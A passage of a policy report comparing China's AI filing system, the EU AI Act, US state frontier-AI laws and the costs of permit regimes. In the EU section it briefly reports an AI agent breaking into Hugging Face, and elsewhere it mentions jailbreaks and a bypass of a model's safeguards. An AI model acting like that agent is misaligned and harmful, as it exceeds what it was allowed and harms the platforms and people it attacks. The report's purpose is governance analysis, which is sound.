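While the US government was influencing releases through export letters and a voluntary framework, China and the European Union (EU) already had binding laws on AI models. Chinese officials examine a named chatbot or image generator before the public can use it. The EU lets developers release a model without prior approval, but it imposes duties on categories of models and uses, and can fine companies that don't fulfill those duties.

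### A filing that works as an approval

China's main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other departments in July 2023, and they took effect in August. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops a model or uses one internally without offering it to the public.

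Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the regulator. The article does not mention approval. It relies on a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after starting the service. On paper, this is closer to notification than to entity-specific authorization.

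In practice, China ended up with two filing systems, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The old algorithm filing continued and was largely a formality. For generative AI offered to the public, officials added a second filing, in which they test the model before launch.

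Scholars had disagreed about whether this amounted to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan reported that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also classifies the Chinese system as approval before market entry. It compares that system with Britain's register of algorithms used by central government, where agencies describe their own systems and no regulator reviews the entries.

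### Own model or someone else's

Whether a service needs the full filing or a lighter registration depends mainly on who controls the underlying model, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a company that helps foreign developers enter the Chinese market.

| How the service gets its model | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| **The company built the model** | Filing |
| **The company runs an open-source model itself** | Filing |
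| **The company has changed a model's weights** | Filing |
| **The service calls a filed model over the internet** | Registration |
| **The service combines a filed model with its own documents** | Often registration, depending on the design |

The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention the publication of weights, but an operator that downloads a model and builds a public chatbot on it needs its own filing. Officials therefore still decide which public services may run on published weights.

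To obtain a filing, the company applies through its local CAC office. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so officials can try the model. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed disagreed about whether local offices did their own testing or passed the file to Beijing. A more recent guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, describes a two-round review by local and national offices. A successful applicant receives a filing number.

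One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. A company that keeps resubmitting has no refusal to contest, much like the scientists whose cannabis applications the DEA left undecided. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

Registration relies on the review of the underlying model. A local office handles it, and Pi and colleagues describe it as record-keeping without substantive prior approval. Once online, a service of either kind must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Officials can warn a provider that breaks the Interim Measures or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

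### The security assessment

The assessment follows a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. Some of the companies assessed under it helped draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

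| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity** | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| **Discrimination** | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| **Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets** | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| **Harm to individuals, such as their health, privacy or reputation** | 7 | 20 | 140 |
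| **Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information** | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The first two groups therefore account for three-quarters of the questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. The model passes only if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks.

A company also needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, assessors sample 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second.

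The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often. Under the standard, the company should repeat the assessment itself after an important update.

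None of the 31 risks explicitly concerns help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an AI system escaping human control. "Endangering national security" might cover some of these, but the method is poorly suited to them because a 90 percent pass mark allows some bad answers. That is tolerable for offensive speech, where one bad answer usually does limited harm, but one answer explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous could do severe harm. The lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise all agreed that officials cared most about content.

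China has begun to address other dangers outside the filing system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes guidelines, updated in September 2025, that call on generative AI companies to prepare for emergencies, monitor for them and respond quickly. A government-affiliated institute also tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two as high risk. These efforts concern preparation and research, not permission to launch. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommended setting capability thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

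*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China regulates AI output more completely than any other jurisdiction, partly by requiring labels on AI-generated content, but that its rules do not cover agents as such (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, but China had not enacted one when the paper appeared in October 2026.

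### How many services, and how long they wait

By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for another 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice for September and October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025.

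| Period | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 446 | 330 |
| **January to October 2026** | 497 | 520 |
| **September and October 2026 alone** | 133 | 224 |

Registrations have overtaken filings, as one would expect if many new products use models that officials have already reviewed. Registration, the lighter route, keeps these products out of the national queue. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering reserving the full process for riskier models.

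The notice for September and October also recorded a change to only one existing filing out of more than 1,100. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates do not seem to lead to a new official decision.

Estimates of the waiting time vary. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that the city's average filing time had fallen to two months after it began giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration. Neither source is neutral, since the officials were promoting their city's digital economy and the vendor has reason to stress the difficulty. They may also be measuring from different points, because a company can spend weeks on its test questions before it applies. If registration does take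 two months or more, it is slower than mere record-keeping should be.

Apple waited much longer. In March 2026 its set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, was still awaiting approval in China when a software fault briefly let some users there switch it on (Ma, 2026, *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*). The CAC approved it in July, along with six other phone services, including Samsung's and Huawei's. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that these were the first smartphone AI services the CAC had approved. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* puts the delay at nearly two years. The official review may explain only part of it, because Apple first had to arrange to use technology from Alibaba and Baidu in the Chinese version.

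The approval also covers only a named service on named kinds of device. In November the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Apple had completed a further filing to add tablets and laptops.

Companies have a financial reason to apply as well as a legal one. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm. Even so, compliance is far from complete. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. This is over six times the number of filed and registered services. The figure covers violations of any kind, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing. Officials clearly still have a lot to police after deciding who may launch.

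### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, unlike in China, a developer may release a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many tasks, without any official decision. The Act's rules for these models work much like a general license in practice, although they are not a permit in Biber and Ruhl's sense.

All developers of general-purpose models must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

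Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", or a risk of large-scale harm, have further duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when the model's final capabilities can't yet be tested. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception.

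A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notification does not start a waiting period, but it means the Commission may learn of a model months before its release. Notification is required by law, unlike the US review, which a developer can decline.

The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Several of these are missing from China's 31 risks.

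The Act does not prescribe exactly how to meet these duties, so the Commission backed a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

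### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

For the first year, the Commission could not penalize anyone for neglecting these duties. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

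The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's first tool and reserves the formal powers for cases that these do not resolve. It reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are carrying it out, but this is the regulator's own assessment, and it gives no example of a practice that a developer changed as a result.

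The office's ability to check for itself depends partly on its staff. Soares reports that it had 145 people in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so the office needs far fewer staff than a regulator that reviews every chatbot. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants the office to concentrate on those companies.

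The powers took effect days too late to cover a case in which an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An association of small European technology firms complained that Europe had responded with silence. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years.

Products can reach Europeans late even when no prior approval is required. Apple announced in June 2026 that it would delay its new Siri AI in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law it has an interest in criticizing, rather than the AI Act, so the case is not evidence that the AI Act delays releases.

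### Checks on high-risk uses

The AI Act comes closer to requiring permission in its rules on particular uses of AI. It lists areas in which an AI system counts as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, border control and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

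Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider usually does this check itself. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database. This is a general license with registration, and it depends heavily on the provider's honesty, as the US rules on inactivated anthrax once did. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an independent body unless the provider has followed official European standards. For AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, the reviewers include the AI requirements in that check. In both cases, an outside reviewer examines a named product and can refuse it.

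None of these checks is compulsory yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards and assessment bodies that rules by category require were not ready.

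The same package brought forward one prohibition. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and no assessment can make such a system lawful.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states also regulate frontier developers by category. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety and security protocols and sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

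*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead author is Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be outdated, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report regards the law as a first step. California still has to settle which companies the law covers, how detailed their published frameworks must be and how officials will sort incident reports. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models independently, or it will have to rely mostly on what companies claim.

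New York's law starts in January 2027 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. These developers must keep users from creating biological weapons or autonomous hacking tools, and must report incidents promptly. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) identifies it as the only US law that requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. The article on state laws mentions annual audits in New York, but if Dunne is right, those need not be independent.

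An auditor can discover that a company does not follow its own protocol, which publishing the protocol alone would not reveal. But the Illinois audit examines the developer's practices and does not license each model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI.

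### What regulators can learn and stop before release

| Rules | What the authorities learn before release | Can they hold up the release? |
|---|---|---|
| **China, filing** | The company's assessment and how the model answers officials' tests | Yes, until they are satisfied |
| **China, registration** | Which filed model the service uses | In principle there is little to review |
| **EU, most general-purpose models** | Only what the developer publishes or they request | No approval step |
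| **EU, models with systemic risk** | That the model exists, often while it is still in development | No approval step, but the Commission can order restrictions |
| **EU, high-risk uses (from December 2027)** | The provider's entry in a database | Only where an outside body must assess the system |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | The developer's safety protocols | No approval step |

Chinese officials have by far the strongest power to stop a public launch, but they use it mainly to control what a model says. They could approve a chatbot that is good at finding software flaws if its answers pass their content review, while blocking another over an answer about history. A developer can also use a powerful model internally without filing it. The EU's duties on developers cover more of the catastrophic risks and begin before release, but a developer that has notified the Commission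 may launch a model before the Commission has tested it.

The Commission's power to recall a model partly makes up for this, but a recall can do little about weights people have already downloaded. Any test that might lead the Commission to intervene therefore has to happen before a developer publishes the weights.

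## What the permissions have cost

Besides paying a fee, the applicant has to prepare a case, which may take surveys, lawyers and consultants, and the agency has to decide it. The applicant can't start until the agency decides, so its customers wait too. Once permits are granted, someone has to monitor the holders. Some decisions are wrong, and the public suffers if an agency admits a dangerous operator or keeps out a useful one.

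With a general license, most of the agency's work comes at the start. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers reissued 56 nationwide permits for work in wetlands and other waters and added one. According to its final rule, the Corps prepared a decision document with an environmental assessment for each permit, took public comments for 30 days and consulted Native American tribes. The permits expire in March 2031, so the Corps must repeat this work by then.

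### The wetland study

Wetland permits offer the best-known direct comparison, because one agency issues both kinds of permission for similar work. Sunding and Zilberman's *The Economics of Environmental Regulation by Licensing* (2002) surveyed the sponsors of 103 applications for projects such as schools, quarries, houses and flood defenses. On average, an individual permit took 788 days and cost $271,596, while a nationwide permit took 313 days and cost $28,915. These costs exclude redesigning the project and replacing lost wetlands. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), Justice Antonin Scalia cited the averages as evidence of the burden on landowners.

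An economic analysis by the EPA (2015) and the Army shows that a few very expensive applications raised the averages. The median cost was $155,000 for an individual permit and $11,800 for a nationwide permit, and individual permits ranged from $7,000 to $1.53 million. Applicants reported their own costs, and two-thirds of the applications came from western states. The National Association of Counties and a foundation whose members include large real estate developers commissioned the study that produced those averages, and both had an interest in high figures.

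The main objection is that larger projects need individual permits and would cost more to document under any system. In fiscal year 2013, the average individual permit covered 5.94 acres of permanent damage to wetlands and other waters, compared with 0.43 acres for the average general permit. Sunding and Zilberman also estimated how cost rises with acreage, which allows a fairer comparison. In 2014 dollars, an individual permit application cost $62,000 plus $16,800 per acre, and a nationwide permit application cost $23,900 plus $13,200 per acre. The table applies both formulas to a half-acre project, the largest that many nationwide permits allow, and adds the Corps's own estimates.

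| Estimate of application cost | Individual permit | Nationwide permit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey average (1999 dollars)** | $271,596 | $28,915 | 9.4 |
| **Survey formula, half-acre project (2014 dollars)** | $70,400 | $30,500 | 2.3 |
| **Corps, low estimate (2024 dollars)** | $21,157 | $5,289 | 4.0 |
| **Corps, high estimate (2024 dollars)** | $42,314 | $17,631 | 2.4 |

For projects of the same size, individual review roughly doubles the cost of applying. Most of the ninefold gap in average costs comes from differences in project size. Even the doubling may overstate the effect of the procedure, because the formulas adjust only for acreage. A half-acre project that needs an individual permit may be unusual in some other way, such as threatening a rare species.

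The cost estimates that the Corps published with the 2026 permits come from a 2001 analysis, adjusted for inflation. The EPA explains that the Corps based that analysis on informal phone interviews with its own staff and with consultants. When one commenter asked the Corps to collect new cost data, it replied that it uses reliable data. Its estimates for individual permits also cover only projects that affect up to three acres, so they leave out the most expensive cases.

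The paperwork accounts for little of the cost. The Corps estimates that a notice under a nationwide permit takes 11 hours to complete, so most of the expense probably comes from the preparation the EPA lists, such as mapping the wetlands, drawing up plans and showing that the builder has tried to limit the damage. A builder may have to do much of this under either kind of permit.

### How long a permit takes

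The study's figures for time are harder to reconcile with the official ones. In *Survey Says*, the law professor Connolly (2007) objects that the Corps completed 88 percent of all permit actions within 60 days in fiscal year 2002, and that many applicants gave it perfect marks in its customer surveys. But the 88 percent covers both general and individual permits, and the great majority were general, so it indicates little about how long an individual permit takes.

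The two sides also count from different starting points. In *Response to "Environmental Regulations and the Housing Market"*, Sunding (2005) divides the 788 days into 383 days of preparation and 405 days between submission and decision. The Corps reported an average of only 127 days at the time. Sunding attributes most of this difference to a "completion game", in which months or years can pass before the Corps accepts that an application is complete and starts counting.

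Both figures can be accurate, because the 127 days cover only the Corps's work once it has a complete application, while the 788 days cover the applicant's whole wait. The longer figure is more relevant to a developer, but the agency isn't responsible for all of it. Some applicants prepare slowly or submit poor applications, and a developer can often arrange finance or seek local approvals while waiting.

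By the Corps's own measure, individual permits took an average of 253 days in fiscal year 2024, and nationwide permits that required its confirmation took 55 days. In 1997, a senior Army official told Congress that the averages were 104 days and 15 days. The categories may not match exactly, but both kinds of permit seem to have become much slower, and individual permits still take several times as long as nationwide ones.

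### What delay costs

Delay can cost far more than the permit application. In the magazine *Regulation* (2003), Sunding describes a hypothetical housing project of 1,000 homes on 200 acres, 40 of them wetlands. The developer spends $500,000 on the permit application and $1.5 million on replacing wetlands. The Corps cuts the project to 900 homes and delays it by two years. Buyers and builders together lose $19.5 million, of which delay accounts for $12.5 million and the application for less than 3 percent.

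This example measures the cost of delay as the interest lost on the total value the finished homes would have had for buyers and builders. It assumes that only the permit holds up construction and that the delay lasts two years, close to the 788 days in the disputed survey. It also leaves out the benefit of the wetlands that the permit saves. Even if the delay were half as long, which would reduce the loss by about $6 million, it would still cost 12 times as much as the application.

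Official estimates mostly omit the costs of delay and redesign. The EPA acknowledges that these can be significant for applicants but excludes them because it lacks reliable data. The consulting firm Brattle (2023), in a report that Sunding co-wrote for an industry coalition, criticizes a later official analysis for the same omission, among other faults. The EPA and Brattle disagree about much else, but both accept that the burden on applicants includes more than application costs.

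### The harm that nobody compares

Small businesses want the Corps to widen the nationwide permits. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within the US government, recommends trying a nationwide permit first for every project. It also asks the Corps to reconsider the half-acre limits, which do not appear in the statute. Home builders told the office that these limits push harmless projects into individual review.

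The Corps says the faster permit gives builders an incentive to shrink their projects until they qualify, which is a reason to keep some limit. If so, the burden of individual review prevents some damage even when nobody goes through it, and raising the limit would weaken that incentive.

The environmental group EWG objects that the Corps, to lighten its own workload, already lets thousands of projects go ahead without individual scrutiny. The Corps estimates that about 31,700 activities a year, or nearly 60 percent, need no notice under the 2026 permits, which makes the total harm hard to check. The cost estimates show that general permits are cheaper to obtain, but none compares the damage done under the two kinds of permit, so they don't show whether the savings exceed any extra damage.

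### Costs across the regimes

The table gives figures for the main regimes, with a dash for each missing figure. The figures allow only rough comparisons because some rows count permissions in force while others count decisions in a year, and the agencies start timing at different points.

| Regime | Permissions | Fee | Days to a decision | Agency budget or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US drug registrations** | Over 2.2 million | $888 for three years (doctors); $3,699 a year (manufacturers of Schedule I or II drugs) | — | $631.5 million; 2,441 positions (fiscal 2026) |
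| **US select agents** | 230 institutions; 8,902 people (2024) | — | No average; one approval in 2024 took about five years | — |
| **US export licenses** | About 30,500 applications processed (2025) | — | 62 on average (2025) | — |
| **UK individual export licences** | 10,921 decisions (2025) | — | 66 percent within 20 working days (early 2026) | — |
| **US radioactive sources, specific licenses** | About 2,700 under the NRC (2026) | $4,800 to apply for oil-well work, plus an annual fee (2023) | — | — |
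| **US radioactive devices, general license** | About 40,000 users (2000) | About $450 a year for one user in ten | None | — |
| **US wetlands, individual permits** | 3,292 issued (fiscal 2014) | — | 253 on average (fiscal 2024) | About 1,200 staff for all Corps permits (2007) |
| **US wetlands, nationwide permits** | About 55,000 activities a year | — | 55 on average with a notice (fiscal 2024); otherwise none | Same staff |
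| **US exemption for Claude Mythos 5** | More than 100 organizations (June 2026) | — | 14 from the first letter | — |
| **Anthropic's cyber program** | — | — | Target of 2 (Defense Access) or 14 (Red Team Access) | — |
| **Chinese AI filings** | 1,245 (October 2026) | — | About 60 to 180 | — |
| **Chinese AI registrations** | 955 (October 2026) | — | About 60 to 90 | — |
| **EU rules for general-purpose AI** | No approval needed | — | None | 145 people in the AI Office (July 2026) |

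Only the DEA row has a current budget for the whole program. The DEA has requested $676.4 million for fiscal year 2027. Its 2026 budget works out to about $287 per registrant, close to the $296 a year that a doctor pays. The $287 covers everything the program does, including investigations and production quotas, so it is not the cost of one review. In 2026 the program has the equivalent of 1,807 full-time workers, or about one for every 1,200 registrants.

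Agencies tend to monitor each permit holder less when they have more of them. As of 2007, the Corps carried out about 7,000 compliance inspections and issued about 100,000 written authorizations a year. The select agent program can inspect far more often because it oversees only 230 institutions.

### When an individual review pays

A simple rule connects these costs to the harm that a review might prevent. Reviewing an operator individually is worthwhile if

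c < Δp × H

where c is the extra yearly cost of the review, Δp is the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of serious misuse, and H is the cost of that misuse if it happens. Suppose that c is $20,000 and that review lowers the chance of misuse by 0.001, or one in a thousand. The misuse would then have to cost more than $20 million for the review to pay.

The $20,000 is a reasonable starting point. By the Corps's estimates, applying for an individual permit costs about $16,000 more than applying for a nationwide permit at the low end and $25,000 more at the high end. But c should also include the agency's work, any extra monitoring, the cost of delay and the loss when officials turn away a harmless applicant. If delay brought the total to $200,000, the harm would have to exceed $200 million.

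Δp is harder to find. It is how much more individual review reduces the chance of misuse than a general license with conditions, which would also deter some misuse. It is smaller than the total chance of misuse because reviewers miss some bad applicants, as they did when GAO's invented companies obtained licenses for radioactive material. It is smaller still if a rejected operator can get the same thing elsewhere. Studies of the end of the buprenorphine waiver could have provided an estimate, but they did not measure misuse.

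The radiation accident at the University of Washington cost $156 million. A $20,000 review would only have to lower the yearly chance of a loss that size by about one in 7,800 to pay for itself, but no regulator could detect such a small change without watching thousands of operators for many years.

An average can also conceal which operators most need review. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 operators, each misuse causes $20 million in harm. Review lowers the yearly chance of misuse by 0.01 for 50 of them and by 0.0001 for the other 950. Reviewing everyone costs $20 million a year and prevents $11.9 million in expected harm, while reviewing only the 50 costs $1 million and prevents $10 million. Individual review is worthwhile here only if the agency can identify the risky group cheaply, for example from the quantity they order or the work they do.

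The rule treats a sure loss of $20,000 as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 million. Many people would pay more than $20,000 to avoid that chance of disaster, particularly if the disaster were irreversible. The rule also doesn't account for who bears the losses. The operator bears much of the cost of review, while strangers may bear the harm.

### How many reviewers it would take

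A staffing example with invented inputs shows how quickly the agency's work grows. Each review takes 40 staff hours, and each employee works 1,800 hours a year. In one version, the agency reviews each operator once a year. In the other, developers release six models a year, and the agency reviews every operator again for each model.

| Operators | Staff-years, one review each | Staff-years, six reviews each |
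|---|---|---|
| **100** | 2.2 | 13 |
| **50,000** | 1,111 | 6,667 |

At 40 hours per review, a small office could review 100 operators a year. Reviewing 50,000 once a year would take 1,111 full-time reviewers, more than half the staff of the DEA's whole diversion program. Reviewing them six times a year would take nearly four times that program's staff. The Corps seems to have spent less than 40 hours on each application. In 2007 its roughly 1,200 staff handled 85,000 to 90,000 applications a year, which left at most about 25 hours for each. But most of those applications were for general permits, and a review of an operator's security could well take longer.

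The example leaves out managers, lawyers, appeals, training, inspections, the applicants' own work and the time they spend waiting. If all 50,000 operators apply on the day a model comes out, 1,111 reviewers will need a year to clear the queue, and the average applicant will wait about six months. Even 100 operators could wait that long if the agency hires only two reviewers. The agency would need about 58 reviewers to answer all 100 within two weeks, and those reviewers would then have little to do until the next release.

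The sixfold increase occurs only if the agency repeats the whole review for every model. It could instead review the operator once and then check only what each new model changes. If each of the five later checks took four hours, the yearly work would be 60 hours per operator, and 50,000 operators would need 1,667 staff-years instead of 6,667. The risk is that the later checks become automatic, as many of the DEA's renewals have.

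An agency without enough staff can let the queue grow or spend less time on each case. If 81 reviewers, as many as the DEA has registration specialists, handled the 50,000 operators in this example, they could spend just under three hours a year on each operator.

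## Which kind of permission fits frontier AI deployment

The break-even rule compares the cost of a review with the harm it prevents, but nobody can yet measure that harm for frontier AI. Officials can still give rough answers to the six simpler questions in the table. The answers depend on whether the permission covers the release of a model, access to a version with fewer safeguards, or use by ordinary customers.

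### Six questions about three permissions

| Question | Releasing a model | Access with fewer safeguards | Ordinary customer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How many parties need permission?** | Five to ten US developers | Hundreds, perhaps hundreds of thousands later | Hundreds of millions |
| **How much harm can one of them do?** | As much as all the model's users together | Up to a major cyberattack | Usually little, unless the safeguards fail |
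| **Can officials see the relevant facts beforehand?** | Partly, by testing the model | Identity and security, but not intentions | Hardly at all |
| **Can they withdraw permission?** | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights | Yes, but the operator keeps what it has learned | Yes, by having the developer close the account |
| **How fast do models change?** | Each new version raises the question again | Faster than the operators do | Often without the customer noticing |
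| **How much room is there for favoritism?** | A lot | A lot | Little, if the rules are public |

The number of applicants limits how closely an agency can review each one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. An agency could review all of them as closely as the select agent program reviews its 230 institutions. It could also examine the 200 or so organizations that belonged to Project Glasswing in June, but it could hardly examine the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expects to need similar tools, and it could not approve ordinary customers one by one. As with greenhouse gases, an activity can still be harmful when too many people engage in it for an agency to review each of them.

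An operator whose model writes exploits on request could attack many victims. An ordinary customer can do much less while the safeguards hold, but one who jailbreaks the model may have much the same abilities as an approved operator, without any vetting. Carefully vetting a few hundred operators therefore achieves little if the public version of the same model is easy to jailbreak.

Tests before release reveal a lot about a model, but not everything. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon researchers still found a way past some of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and how much computing power it uses on each request, so testing the model alone can miss what an operator can do with it. Officials can more easily check an operator's identity, credentials and security, but not its intentions, so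 someone also has to monitor what the operator does after approval.

The biggest difference between hosted models and published weights is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to shut off two hosted models in June, and it did. Nobody could do that with published weights, so an official review of them has to come before publication. This is the best argument for requiring individual approval to publish the weights of a very dangerous model. The argument is weaker if foreign developers publish equally capable weights, because refusing approval then prevents little.

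Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an approval tied to one version would soon be out of date. An operator's identity and security change more slowly, so an agency could approve an operator for a fixed period and reconsider the approval only when a new model can do something much more dangerous.

Favoritism is a particular risk when a few named companies compete for decisions worth billions of dollars. Published rules leave officials less to bargain with, but they can still write a rule to suit one company, for example by setting a threshold just above its size.

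For ordinary customers, nearly every consideration favors a general license. The case for individual approval of a model's release is mixed. There are few developers to review and published weights cannot be recalled, but testing is limited, the technology changes quickly, and officials could show favoritism. For access with fewer safeguards, individual approval is a better fit because the potential harm is greater and officials can check much of what matters about an operator, but only while there are enough staff to examine the applicants.

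### Where the older regimes mislead

Drugs are physical and countable, so the DEA can cap how many pills a company makes, and a patient who takes a pill uses it up. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them any number of times without using them up. Pathogens are more like weights than drugs are, because a scientist can grow a whole culture from one cell, but that takes a laboratory, and sending a culture abroad is harder than uploading a file.

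The developer of a hosted model can watch requests as they arrive, so the kind of monitoring that failed in the opioid epidemic should be easier for hosted models than for drugs. This monitoring is practically impossible for models whose weights have been published.

The NRC can approve the design of a radioactive gauge once because the gauge does the same job for every buyer. A general-purpose model does whatever each user asks, within its safeguards, and the developer can change it overnight. Reviewing the product instead of the user makes more sense for a narrow product, such as Anthropic's scanner for software flaws, than for a model that anyone can prompt freely.

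Export law works better for chips, which are physically shipped across borders, than for a model that stays on an American server. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading, and that better domestic rules need not stifle competition.

Wetland permits limit harm by area, and AI has no equally good unit. Computing power is a rough unit for limiting chip exports, but the amount of text a model produces does not reliably indicate harm, because one short answer could do more damage than a million long ones. The end of the buprenorphine waiver is a poor guide to what would happen if a government lifted a restriction on a model. The number of prescribers grew, but few additional patients received the drug, partly because of remaining insurance and pharmacy barriers. By contrast, an AI company can offer a new model to all its existing customers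 on the same day.

### Licensing each model

Early American proposals would have licensed the models themselves. In 2023, Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal and Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licenses for advanced AI models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how such a system might work at three stages. In its example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need another to train a model there and would apply again before offering the model to customers.

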